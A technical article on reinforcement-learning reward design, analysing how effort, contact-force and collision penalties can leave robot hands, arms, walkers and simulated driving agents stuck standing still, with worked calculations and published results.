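With the product, walking scores better than standing when

T(walking)/T(standing) > exp(c × extra penalty)

The amount of task reward a motionless robot already collects therefore matters. Ji and colleagues give up to 3 points for matching the commanded speed and up to 3 for matching the turning rate, and add the two before multiplying. If we ignore a small term for foot timing, a robot that stands still when commanded to walk straight ahead at 0.5 m/s earns about 5.3 of the 6 points. Walking perfectly earns more than standing still only if it adds less than about 0.6 to the penalty. When the commanded speed is 3.5 m/s, the standing robot still earns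 3 points for not turning, and the limit rises to about 3.5.

The robot learned to run at up to 3.75 m/s, so the limit evidently didn't prevent it from moving. Multiplying the speed and turning rewards together as well would leave a motionless robot with almost no reward under a fast command, but it would also weaken the learning signal for a robot early in training that gets only one of them right.

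PyTorch's guide *Things to consider when debugging RL* suggests trying a product of the reward terms, rather than a sum, when an agent favors an easy part of the reward, such as keeping its actions small. For a walker, the designer should first work out how much the task terms reward standing still, because the product preserves that reward too.

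## Robot arms penalised for contact, force and jerky motion

A robot hand has to touch an object to grasp, press or move it. If the designer penalises forceful contact, an untrained hand incurs the penalty on the way to almost every reward, but can avoid it completely by staying in the air.

Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem on the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 20 motors. Its fingers move by tendons, which makes it prone to wear. They define the impact m at a fingertip as the increase in force from one step to the next:

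m = max(0, next force − current force)

Holding a steady force therefore has no penalty, however large the force is. Since some impact is unavoidable, the penalty is very small for gentle contacts and close to m itself for hard ones:

penalty = m/(1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

In the basic task, the hand earns 1 point when a fingertip presses a block with more than 5 newtons (N), which also ends the episode. The hand acts 20 times a second. The table shows what it would earn by building up to 5 N in equal steps. These are original calculations for one fingertip pushing in one direction.

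| Steps to reach 5 N | Time taken | Impact penalty | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 4.99 | −3.99 |
| 2 | 0.1 s | 3.66 | −2.66 |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 0.91 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 0.60 | +0.40 |
| 10 | 0.5 s | 0.24 | +0.76 |

Doing nothing gives a return of 0, so any press that takes at least a fifth of a second scores better. But an untrained hand knocks rather than pressing gradually, and a single 3 N knock brings a penalty of 2.64, more than twice the reward for finishing the task.

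Agents trained on the task reward alone quickly learned to press the block, but with a lot of impact. When Huang and colleagues added the penalty, the agents reliably got stuck avoiding all contact, because they encountered the penalty before they found the reward. By the arithmetic above, avoiding contact was a local optimum.

### Curiosity about the penalty

To get the hand touching things again, Huang and colleagues tried two versions of a reward for surprise. One trains five neural networks to predict the hand's next state and rewards the agent when the prediction is poor. The other trains the networks to predict the impact penalty and rewards poor predictions only when the hand makes contact.

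Predicting the next state didn't help much. The agent kept moving its fingers into odd positions that the networks predicted poorly, and it rarely touched the block. Agents that were curious about the penalty learned to press the block gently, and they learned as quickly as agents with no penalty. These results come from simulation, with five random seeds per method.

The bonus does more than reward curiosity, however. Together with the penalty, it adds up to

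A × surprise − (1 − A) × penalty

where A is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. Gentle contacts are therefore almost free. If A has the same shape as the curve in the impact penalty, with its midpoint at 2 (one of the settings in the experiments), the hand is excused about 98% of the penalty for a 1 N step but almost none of the penalty for a 5 N step. Huang and colleagues do say that the bonus is partly meant to offset the penalty, but they report no run with this discount and without the surprise. The discount may account for much of the improvement. It also stays in place after the networks have learned to predict the penalty, so the agent finishes training on a more lenient reward than the one that trapped it.

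In a second task, the impact penalty helped. The block breaks if the impact exceeds 3 N, which ends the episode with a reward of −0.5, and success earns 5. If every attempt ends in one of these two ways, an agent breaks even by succeeding only about 9% of the time. Even so, agents without the impact penalty never learned the task. They broke the block a few times and then avoided it.

Agents with the impact penalty did better, and those that were also curious about it learned fastest. The impact penalty probably worked better because it shrinks as the touch gets softer. The penalty for breaking the block is the same at 4 N as at 10 N, so it doesn't guide the hand towards a softer touch.

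On the real hand, with three seeds and 25,000 training steps, only the agents with curiosity about the penalty learned to press gently. The agents with the penalty alone and those with curiosity about the next state did not learn the basic task. Pressing a block is a very simple contact task, and nearly all useful exploration in it involves touching the block, so curiosity about contact might help less in a task where the hand also has to move objects.

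### Making light contact free

Later projects often change the penalty so that ordinary contact doesn't trigger it. Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*, trained a robot arm in simulation to insert pegs, mesh gears and thread nuts without knowing exactly where the parts were. The arm has to feel its way, so contact is part of the search. Its force penalty is

β × max(0, force − threshold)

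where β is the penalty weight. Below the threshold, touching a part has the same penalty as staying clear of it, namely none. The arm also earns reward for bringing the parts closer together, so it has a reason to approach them from the start.

With this design, the penalty improved performance on the real robot. At the same controller stiffness, arms trained with the penalty inserted the peg in 84% of 45 trials, compared with 71% for arms trained without it. For the gear, the rates were 98% and 73%. The peg difference could be due to chance, but the gear difference is too large for that. Without the penalty, the nut always slipped out of the gripper. Too much force caused failures in these tasks, so the penalty and the task reward mostly favored the same behavior.

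A threshold can also be too low for the task. Noseworthy and colleagues tested a plastic buckle that needs 15 N to snap shut. The arm receives its threshold as an input, so they could change it without retraining. They started at 7.5 N and raised the threshold by 5 N after each attempt until the arm detected success. The buckle closed in all ten trials, nine times on the third attempt, when the threshold was 17.5 N. An arm with a fixed threshold of 7.5 N would usually have pushed too gently to close the buckle, and more training at that threshold might not have helped.

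*GentleHumanoid* (2025) uses a similar allowance for a humanoid that touches people and objects. The robot is penalised only when the force exceeds the safety limit by more than 10 N, a margin meant to keep the policy from becoming "overly conservative". Unlike the penalty in *FORGE*, this one is a fixed amount, so other terms in the reward have to distinguish a slight excess from a dangerous one.

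Capping the penalty is another option. *PatternDex* (2026) trains two robot hands to handle objects with moving parts, and penalises fingertips that touch the object far from their target points. It caps the penalty at 3 to keep it from overwhelming the reward for touching the right points. As with clipping for walking robots, correcting one of several bad contacts may not reduce the penalty at all once a hand has reached the cap.

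*GeCCo* temporarily reduces a penalty that the robot can't avoid. When the robot receives a new contact target, a foot correctly placed at the old target is now in the wrong place, so the reward reduces the penalty for wrong contact while the foot is still there. Training also ends an episode if the robot makes no progress through its contact stages for 8 seconds, which limits how long it can collect reward by waiting.

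A more thorough change is to reward the right amount of force. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) gives a robot hand a commanded force and penalises the difference between that and the force at its fingertips. A hand that never touches the object is therefore penalised for the full commanded force. When trained with the fingertip term alone, the hand made contact but used low joint torques, which could leave its grip weak. With only a corresponding term for joint torques, contact forces were low. Training with both terms produced a firm grip over a wide range of forces.

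*Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) builds on the excess-force penalty from *FORGE* and also rewards the robot for bringing the interaction force close to a target derived from its command.

### A controlled test of learning the task first

Designers can also leave a penalty unchanged and delay it until the arm has learned the task. Freitag and colleagues provide the best evidence on this for robot arms. As the opening section explained, their reward is

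(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour term

The behaviour term for the arms subtracts the size of the action, the change in the action since the last step, and the change in joint velocity, so an arm that stays still avoids all three penalties. The paper calls the change in joint velocity "jerk", though it is closer to acceleration.

These penalties are proportional to the size of a movement rather than its square, which makes it harder for the agent to start moving. A squared penalty is negligible for very small movements. In Vastola and colleagues' model with a dense task reward, a squared penalty makes the agent undershoot but never stop, while a proportional penalty can make the best action exactly zero.

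In a one-step simplification, the arm gains by starting to move only if the task reward rises more than w/(1 − w) times as fast as the penalties. This ratio is 1/3 at w = 0.25, 1 at w = 0.5 and 3 at w = 0.75. Raising w from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore makes the penalties nine times heavier relative to the task reward.

Training has two phases. In the first, w is 0. The second starts when the task reward has stopped rising and is more than 1.5 times what a random policy earned during the first 10,000 steps. To detect the plateau, Freitag and colleagues fit a line to the recent averages, with a method that limits the influence of outliers, and check that its slope is close to zero. The comparison with a random policy matters because the reward curve is also flat before learning begins. After the switch, w rises linearly to its final value over 200,000 steps, of the 2 million used for the arms.

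The agents use SAC or TD3, a more stable, two-critic successor to DDPG. Both algorithms learn from a replay buffer, where Freitag and colleagues store the task reward and the behaviour term separately so they can recalculate the reward for old experience whenever w changes.

They compared this schedule with training on the full reward from the start. The comparison used four robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill3 benchmark, a wheeled robot that drives to a goal, and 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. The results are averages over both algorithms.

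| Setting | Measure | Full reward from the start | Task first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arms, w = 0.25 | Success rate | 62.1% | 97.6% |
| Mobile robot, w from 0.25 to 0.75 | Success rate | 52.4% | 65.8% |
| DeepMind Control, w = 0.5 | Task reward (maximum 1) | 0.419 | 0.594 |
| DeepMind Control, w = 0.5 | Full reward | 0.637 | 0.690 |

The last row gives scores on the reward that both groups were supposed to maximise. The scheduled agents scored higher, so the other agents had missed better policies.

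For the arms, the average full reward rose from 0.282 to 0.349, and nearly all of the net increase came from one task, in which the arm uses a tool to pull a cube. Without the schedule, TD3 averaged −0.02 on that task and SAC averaged 0.00, roughly what one would expect from arms that hardly moved. With the schedule, TD3 averaged 0.23 and SAC 0.29. On the other three tasks, small gains and losses in the full reward cancelled out.

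The gain in success can't have come from that task alone. If the tasks count equally, an average of 62.1% means the other three averaged at most about 83% without the schedule. So the schedule made arms more successful at these tasks too, but the successful arms incurred enough extra penalties that their full reward stayed about the same.

### Evidence that the agents were standing still

An earlier version of this work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2024), includes numbers that show idleness much more directly than a success rate does. Its reward is the task reward plus a weight times the behaviour term, which on the DeepMind tasks is minus the average size of the action.

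As with DDPG, the designer sets TD3's exploration noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 in these experiments. An agent whose network always outputs zero would therefore still take actions with an average size of about 0.08, and over 1,000 steps it would score −80 if it earned nothing from the task. (This is an original calculation.)

On finger-spin, in which a simulated finger has to keep an object spinning, TD3 scored −80 with a standard deviation of 1 at both nonzero penalty weights, presumably by doing almost nothing. On cheetah-run, a running task, it scored −77. With the task-first schedule, TD3 scored 501 and 561 on finger-spin at the two weights. SAC went from −118, a little lower than TD3's score because SAC adds its own noise, to 545 and 630, so doing nothing was clearly a local optimum on finger-spin.

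The 2026 results fit the same explanation. The reported averages are too high for a behaviour term that is always negative, so Freitag and colleagues probably rescaled it so that zero action earns 1. At w = 0.5, an idle TD3 agent would then average about 0.46. Without the schedule, TD3 scored 0.46 on both finger-spin and cheetah-run. With the schedule, it reached 0.77 on finger-spin but stayed at 0.46 on cheetah-run, where SAC rose from 0.42 to 0.62. A schedule evidently doesn't always keep an agent moving, even when a better policy exists.

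### Where the schedule did less well

All the 2026 comparisons used three random seeds, and the ablation that reset parts of the agent used two. None of the experiments used a real robot. On the arms, success fell as w rose above 0.25 and was near zero for both groups at w = 0.75.

Scheduled agents performed every task at least as well except finger-turn-easy, where the finger has to turn an object to a target position. The full reward also fell on that task, from 0.56 to 0.49 for TD3 and from 0.71 to 0.65 for SAC.

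On some other tasks, only the full reward fell. On fish-swim, for example, it dropped from 0.51 to 0.38 for TD3, with large differences between seeds. Freitag and colleagues explain that this mostly happens when the task reward is low and the unscheduled agent collects the behaviour term without learning the task. A fish that barely moves would score close to 0.5, so an agent that swims badly gets a lower full reward than one that doesn't try.

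Other projects have had mixed results. Freitag and colleagues cite Leyendecker and colleagues (2022), who found that training on the full reward in robotic assembly led to local optima, and that raising the penalty weights as task success increased solved the problem. Freitag and colleagues also cite a study of truck driving that found a three-stage version largely ineffective.

### The mobile robot and the reward for arriving

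The wheeled robot has to reach a goal among fixed and moving obstacles. It earns 10 for arriving and a small reward for progress along a planned path. Its behaviour term covers speed, acceleration and distance from the path. Freitag and colleagues left out a collision penalty because they found that it mainly hindered exploration and didn't lead to better final policies.

Most of these behaviour terms range from −1 to 1. The designers chose this over −1 to 0 so that the robot wouldn't learn to crash immediately to end the episode. Upright bonuses are meant to remove the same incentive. A parked robot gets +1 for not accelerating but −0.97 for being far below its target speed of 1.2 m/s, while a robot cruising at that speed gets +1 for both. Parking is therefore much less attractive here than for the arms, which may be one reason the schedule raised success by only 13 percentage points. The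 success rates don't separate crashes from timeouts.

The reward for arriving isn't weighted by (1 − w), so it stays at 10 throughout. When Freitag and colleagues did weight it, it fell to 5 at w = 0.5, and the SAC agent with the schedule learned the task less well. They conclude that ignoring the goal and optimising only the behaviour terms had become the better policy. Keeping the reward for arriving at full size can fix this problem, which remains even if the agent learns the task first.

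The 2024 version never reduced the task reward, and it gave a reward of 100 for arriving. SAC with the schedule kept a high success rate at every penalty weight up to 1. Freitag and colleagues also tested which terms belong in the first phase. Adding any one of the behaviour terms to the rewards for progress and arrival lowered the success rate over 300,000 steps of training, so none of them helped an untrained agent learn the task.

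### Network weights or stored experience

Unlike an untrained agent, an agent starting the second phase has neural networks that can already do the task and a replay buffer that contains successful attempts. Both versions of the work tested which of these matters by deleting one at the start of that phase, but they reached different conclusions.

In 2024, Freitag and colleagues ran this test with TD3 on three DeepMind tasks. Resetting the networks made performance substantially worse, while emptying the buffer made little difference. They concluded that the benefit comes mainly from the pretrained networks.

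In 2026, Freitag and colleagues used SAC on finger-spin and the tool task. Resetting the networks disrupted training immediately after the switch, but the agents soon recovered and finished at a similar level. Emptying the buffer made training less stable but also had little effect on the final result. Freitag and colleagues call both parts vital and say that reusing experience is critical for stability.

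In both studies, agents could eventually do without their old experience. The results differ on whether agents could do without their trained networks, most likely because the penalty was introduced at different speeds. The 2024 version applied the full penalty immediately, so an agent with new networks had to learn the task under the conditions that had trapped the unscheduled agents. A buffer full of successes wasn't enough, much as successful data failed to rescue Matheron and colleagues' stuck DDPG agents. In 2026, the penalty started at zero again and rose over 200,000 steps, which gave the new networks time to relearn the task. The algorithms and most of the tasks also differed, so this explanation needs testing, for example by resetting both the networks and the buffer under an immediate penalty and under a gradual one.

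The exact timing matters little for an agent that keeps both. In the 2026 tests, an instant switch did almost as well as a gradual one. Starting the second phase after 500,000 or 1 million steps worked about as well as the automatic rule. Starting it after 250,000 steps did worse, but still beat training on the full reward from the start.

This is useful for designers who train with PPO, which discards its data after each round of updates. They can't carry old experience into the second phase, but the 2024 result suggests that carrying over the trained networks is enough.

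## Driving agents that stay parked to avoid a crash

A parked car rarely hits anything, so if a designer penalises crashes, an agent that can't yet drive well may do best by staying parked. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the simplest published driving rewards. A simulated car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road. A trip lasts up to 9 seconds, and a crash doesn't end it, so a car can be penalised several times in one trip.

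Suppose a beginner reaches its goal on 10% of trips and averages half a collision or off-road event per trip. Its expected return is

0.1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 = −0.275

A parked car scores 0 if nothing hits it. The beginner would have to average fewer than 0.13 events per trip to match that. A competent driver scores close to 1, so parking is only a local optimum.

In self-play, copies of the same policy drive all the cars. Early in training, the other cars move at random and may hit a parked one, so the return from staying parked is probably below 0. It would rise towards 0 as the other cars become more cautious, which could make agents more likely to settle on staying parked just as they start to learn.

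Cornelisse and colleagues warn that agents can freeze under a reward like this. A car that drives at random is much more likely to hit the edge of the road than to reach its goal, so most of its early feedback is negative. Training then makes the actions that preceded the penalties, including strong acceleration, less likely. The agents learn to stay on the road but don't head for their goals. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

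### How large a penalty for rare accidents has to be

A penalty of 0.75 is less than the reward for a single successful trip. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that only an enormous penalty would make accidents very rare. In their example, a car learns to overtake. A trip without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car overtakes and how smoothly it drives, and an accident scores −r.

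Compare a defensive policy that never has an accident with a reckless one that has an accident with probability p. On its other trips, the reckless policy scores higher by an amount g, because it overtakes more often. When p is small, the defensive policy has the higher return only if

p × r > g

so r has to be larger than g/p. Since g can be as large as 2, r has to be of the order of 1/p. To keep accidents below one in a billion trips, the penalty has to be around a billion.

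This makes the return extremely noisy. The variance is the average of the squared return minus the square of the average return. Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first part, and the average return can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p). Therefore

variance ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

With r = 1/p, the right-hand side is about 1/p − 4. If one trip in a billion ends in an accident, the standard deviation of the return is about 32,000, although trips without an accident differ by at most 2 points. The agent would need about a billion trips to estimate its average return to within a point, and about as many to see one accident.

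A standard way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, before each update. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this doesn't solve the problem, because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate.

These figures describe a driver that is already very safe. Returns are far noisier for a beginner that crashes on 10% of trips. With a penalty of a billion, its return has a standard deviation of 300 million, and it would need roughly 10¹⁷ trips to detect a one-point difference in how well it overtakes. (This is an original calculation.) It would need only thousands of trips to detect a small change in its crash rate. Such an agent can learn to avoid crashes, most easily by not driving, long before it can learn anything about overtaking.

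The argument assumes that recklessness gains about a point per trip. If it gains only 0.01, the penalty can be 100 times smaller, but that is still 10 million. The argument also assumes that dangerous situations are as rare in training as on real roads. A simulator can stage them much more often, so the agent doesn't have to wait a billion trips for an accident.

The argument also treats every trip without an accident as equally safe, so the agent learns nothing from a near miss. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) recommends adding a penalty that depends on risk, for example one that applies when the time to a likely collision falls below a threshold. This penalizes the agent before it crashes, but a parked car with nobody approaching avoids this penalty too.

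Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead take safety out of the reward. Their learned policy chooses a target speed, a position on the road and which cars to let go first. A separate planner, which doesn't learn, picks a path for the next second that fits these choices. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to where another car is likely to be. The learner no longer needs a huge accident penalty, but the car's safety depends on how accurately the planner predicts where other cars will be. They demonstrated the method on a merge where cars from both sides have to cross over, but used proprietary software and gave no success rates.

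### What published rewards say about crashing

Knox and colleagues calculated how safe a car has to be before a published reward function gives driving a higher score than staying parked. They closely examined 10 of the 19 papers in their study, and nine of these gave enough information for the calculation.

They began with preference orderings, checking whether each reward function ranks two trips the way people would. Almost anyone would rather have a car stay parked than drive halfway and crash, but seven of the nine reward functions score the crash higher.

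| Task and year | Main source of reward | Collision penalty | Parked | Crash halfway | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | 1 for arriving | 10 | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | None, only penalties | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
| City driving, 2017 | 1 per metre | Up to 0.00002 | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving, 2018 | Speed | 50 or 100 | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
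| Highway driving, 2019 | Speed and overtaking | 10 | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | Speed | 10 | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| City driving, 2020 | Matching a target speed | 1 | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |
| City driving with a planner, 2020 | Arriving and keeping clear of obstacles | 50 | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Racing video game, 2018 | Speed | None | 0 | 532,980 | 1,065,960 |

The returns are undiscounted and depend on assumed speeds and route lengths. For the crowd task, Knox and colleagues report −515.71 as the return for crashing, but their formula gives about −2,342, which also fits their later results.

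The 2017 city reward came with CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. According to Knox and colleagues' account of its units, the penalty for the heaviest possible collision damage equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. Agents trained on the seven rewards still have a reason not to crash, because a completed trip scores about two to three times as much as one that ends halfway. But even a car that is certain to crash halfway scores higher than a parked one, so a crash penalty is unlikely to keep these agents parked.

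Under the other two rewards, parking scores higher than crashing, so each has a break-even success rate. Knox and colleagues call this rate the indifference point and convert it into a distance per collision. In their simpler example, the intersection task, the car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds and 10 for a collision, and earns 1 for getting across. The time limit is 20 seconds, and a successful crossing takes about 4 seconds.

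- A parked car pays the time penalty 100 times, for a return of −1.
- A successful car pays it 20 times and earns 1, for a return of 0.8.
- A car that crashes halfway pays it 10 times and loses 10, for a return of −10.1.

The success rate at the indifference point is

p = (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

which is about 5.06 successful crossings per crash. The crossing is about 0.02 km long, and the crash adds half a crossing, so

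distance per collision = (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 ≈ 0.11 km

Under this reward, a car that crashes less than once every 110 metres scores higher than a parked one.

The time penalty accounts for part of this. Without it, the indifference point would be about 0.21 km. With a limit of 60 seconds, which the designers used for intersections with blocked views, it would be about 0.05 km if the crossing still took 4 seconds. (Both figures are original calculations.) A time penalty meant to get a car moving therefore also lowers the level of safety at which driving scores better than parking.

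The crowd reward has the strictest indifference point of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues compared this with human drivers, including a rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. At the indifference point, a car would crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (They note that real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to the racing game.)

Crash penalties may be so lenient partly because designers tune them by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward this way until the agent learned to drive acceptably. A designer who does this will probably lower any crash penalty that makes the car stay parked.

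### A penalty that suits a finished driver parks a beginner

In the intersection task, driving scores at least as well as parking if the collision penalty is no more than 1.8k + 0.9, where k is the number of crossings the car completes per crash. The table applies this formula, which we derived ourselves, to drivers of different skill.

| Crossings completed without a crash | Largest collision penalty before parking scores higher |
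|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 83.5% | 10 |
| 99% | 179 |
| 99.9% | 1,799 |
| All but about 1 in 1.24 million | About 2.2 million |

The last row corresponds to one crash per 24,800 km, a human rate that Cornelisse and colleagues cite for San Francisco. The match is rough because intersections are probably more dangerous per kilometre than other roads. To make parking score higher than driving for any driver who crashes more often than this, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 to 2.2 million. But with that penalty, a car that completes 99.9% of its crossings would score far higher by staying parked.

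That ranking is right for real roads, where a car that crashes once in a thousand crossings shouldn't be driving. The same reward causes problems when the agent is practicing in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody and the agent needs experience. In *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) found that over 80% of the roughly 100 CARLA studies they surveyed used model-free methods. A model-free agent doesn't learn a model to predict the results of its actions, so it usually has to crash to find out what causes crashes.

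Knox and colleagues accept that a large collision penalty can trap an agent in a local optimum of not moving, but they don't accept that the true reward should therefore penalize collisions less. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or training with a smaller penalty that rises to its true value as the policy improves. The true reward would stay fixed throughout, and the temporary reduction in the penalty would count as shaping.

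They did not test such a schedule, but judging by the table, the penalty has to stay below the limit for the agent's current skill. If it rises on a fixed timetable and passes that limit, parking becomes the better choice again. A schedule tied to the measured crash rate would be safer, though measuring very low rates takes a great many trips. Neither schedule removes the noise that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe, because it returns as the penalty approaches its full size.

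### An agent that waited at green lights

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest documented case of a driving agent that learned to stand still. They trained PPO agents in CARLA with the reward from Roach, a popular earlier method. Hand-written rules calculate a desired speed, position and heading, and the reward adds up terms for being close to each.

When each update used a mini-batch of 1,024 samples, the agent got stuck standing still on many routes. This lost it some of the speed reward, but it still scored well on position and heading. By the end of training it had started to accelerate but had not learned to steer. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. This agent scored 2 out of 100, compared with 34 for agents trained with mini-batches of 256. Standing still was therefore a local optimum that agents could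 escape with smaller batches. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches smooth out the updates, leaving less randomness to move the agent out of a local optimum.

They don't blame the crash penalty for this. However, position and heading terms can have much the same effect, because a parked car keeps its good scores while a beginner loses points as soon as it drives badly. The 2020 city reward in Knox and colleagues' survey, which belongs to the same family as Roach's, shows how. At a target speed of 30 km/h, a parked car earns 0.25 per step. A beginner at exactly the right speed, but 1 metre off centre and pointing 10 degrees off course, earns

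1 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25

which is no better than parking, and it could crash at any moment.

Some agents trained with the Roach reward also learned to wait at green lights. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. CARLA's lights often stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so an agent that waits through the green soon earns the full speed reward again. If a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10, for example, waiting would earn about 81% as much per second as perfect driving under the 2020 reward's speed term, with little risk of a crash. Many of Jaeger and colleagues' agents eventually stopped waiting at green lights, but the final policies still slowed down as they approached them.

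This case shows that a driving agent can get stuck standing still, but it doesn't test crash penalties. The indoor-robot experiments in the next section vary the collision penalty.

### Penalties for standing still

Abouelazm and colleagues list two common ways to discourage stopping: a penalty for every time step and a penalty for zero speed. Some designers also end the episode when the car stops making progress, as in the racing game, or when it stands still with no obstacle or red light ahead, as in the 2020 city task.

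A time penalty can make a car crash on purpose. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a case where an obstacle blocks the car's path. If the penalties for waiting add up to more than the collision penalty, the car scores higher by driving into the obstacle. Under the roundabout reward, the car loses 1 point per second of waiting, 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving the lane, so a car stuck for more than about 11 seconds would score higher by crashing. The intersection reward avoids this because the car loses only 0.05 points per second of waiting, or at most 3 points over 60 seconds, and 10 for a collision.

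A rule against zero speed also allows the car to creep. In the 2020 city task, a car moving at 1 km/h along the centre of its lane satisfies the rule and earns about 0.275 per step when the target speed is 30 km/h. With the task's discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to 27.5 if the car continues indefinitely. Driving at full speed earns more if the car averages more than about 4 seconds between crashes and otherwise drives perfectly. (This is also an original calculation.) Creeping should therefore attract only a very poor driver.

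The city task with a planner has a less obvious weakness, which is that it rewards the car for keeping clear of obstacles even when it is parked on an empty street. This adds up to 2,700 points over the 360-second limit. A penalty for going slower than the target speed takes away about 6,000, which is why Knox and colleagues get such a low return for parking. Without that penalty, a parked car would score about 2,290 and a successful one 550, so doing nothing would be the global optimum.

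In this task, however, the agent sets its own target speed by choosing to speed up or slow down. If it can lower the target almost to zero, it can creep along with little speed penalty and keep collecting points for empty space. Knox and colleagues don't report an agent doing this, and a minimum target speed would prevent it.

### Penalties that grow with speed

A penalty that rises with speed is smaller for slow collisions. In the crowd task, the agent loses 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points for a collision at speed v, and 1 point for each second that passes. Abouelazm and colleagues favor this kind of formula because it reflects how serious a crash is, whereas a fixed penalty is the same for a slow bump and a high-speed crash.

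It also gives an unskilled driver an alternative to parking. Suppose a trip is 40 metres long and the car crashes with probability q, whatever its speed. Leaving out a small penalty for changes in speed, the expected cost is

40/v + 1,000q(v² + 0.5)

and the best speed is the cube root of 0.02/q. The table gives the results, which are original calculations.

| Crash probability per trip | Best speed (m/s) | Expected cost |
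|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 23 |
| 1% | 1.3 | 53 |
| 5% | 0.7 | 106 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 153 |

Parking for the full 120 seconds incurs a penalty of 120, so driving is better as long as the crash probability is below about 6%. The agent should creep at first and speed up as it improves, without any schedule. If the penalty were fixed at its value for 1.35 m/s, the trained car's average speed, driving at that speed would be better than parking only if the crash probability were below about 4%. A slower car probably also crashes less often, which would favor creeping even more.

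A beginner with a 10% chance of crashing still does better by parking, although the formula also subtracts 500 points when a pedestrian walks into a stationary car.

### Paying only for progress along the route

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the Roach reward with one that pays for completing the route:

reward = share of route completed in this step × soft penalty factors − T

The whole route is worth 100 points. Each soft penalty factor is 1 when the car follows a rule and lower when it breaks one, for example by speeding. A collision or another serious infraction ends the episode, so the car earns no points for the rest of the route. T is an extra penalty of 1 for collisions and running red lights, and 0 for everything else.

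Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that the agent would not lose points early in training by starting to drive. A parked car scores 0, so a beginner that breaks no other rules gains by driving if it covers, on average, more than 1% of the route before it crashes. That is 10 to 20 metres on their test routes, which are 1 to 2 km long. They also advise against setting a soft factor to zero for anything a beginner can't avoid, such as an uncomfortable ride, because the agent would then earn nothing for its progress.

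They compared the two rewards with five training runs for each setting.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The simpler reward did worse with small batches, probably because it gives the agent fewer hints about how to drive. With larger batches it did best and didn't leave the agent standing still. Large batches also let Jaeger and colleagues collect data on many simulators at once. With 300 million samples and mini-batches of 16,384, the driving score reached 64 and the car completed 82% of its routes on average. A rule-based planner with extra information about the test scenarios scored 73. The planner averaged 12.5 km/h, compared with 16.4 km/h for the trained agent, and received more than four times as many penalties for driving too slowly.

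This reward fails Knox and colleagues' first check. A car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, and a parked car scores 0. The main deterrent to crashing is losing the points for the rest of the route, which are many at the start of a trip but few near the end. With 1% of the route left, a crash lowers the score by at most 2 points. The reward gets an agent moving early in training, but a designer can't use it to judge whether the trained agent is safe enough to use.

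Knox and colleagues raise another problem with rewarding progress. The reward gives the same average score to a car that always stops halfway and a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others, although most passengers would prefer the second car.

On nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, every episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. Jaeger and colleagues therefore added a constant reward for every step to keep the car avoiding crashes after it arrived. The reward works like a simulated walker's upright bonus, and a parked car collects it too. The agent scored about 91 out of 100 and completed most of its routes, so the reward evidently didn't keep it parked.

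### Practice on a very large scale

Cornelisse and colleagues kept their collision penalty and relied on extensive, varied practice, training cars with PPO for about a billion steps on 10,000 scenarios from recorded traffic. Each goal was a place that a human driver had reached within 9 seconds, so even a car moving at random should sometimes reach it. They advise using an entropy bonus large enough that the agent reaches some goals early, before the penalties discourage it from moving. Their own bonus had a weight of only 0.0001, but as the toy-car calculations showed, the effect of such a weight depends on how the algorithm scales its learning signal.

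After a day of training on one graphics processor, the cars reached their goals 99.8% of the time in 10,000 new scenarios. Some cars raised this figure because they started next to their goals and only had to stay put. When Cornelisse and colleagues left those cars out of the results for the training scenarios, 99.4% reached their goals, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road. At most 0.6% stayed parked, so the penalty of 0.75 did not teach the agents to do nothing in this set-up. The researchers varied the number of training scenarios but not the penalties, so their results don't show how large a penalty would have kept the agents parked.

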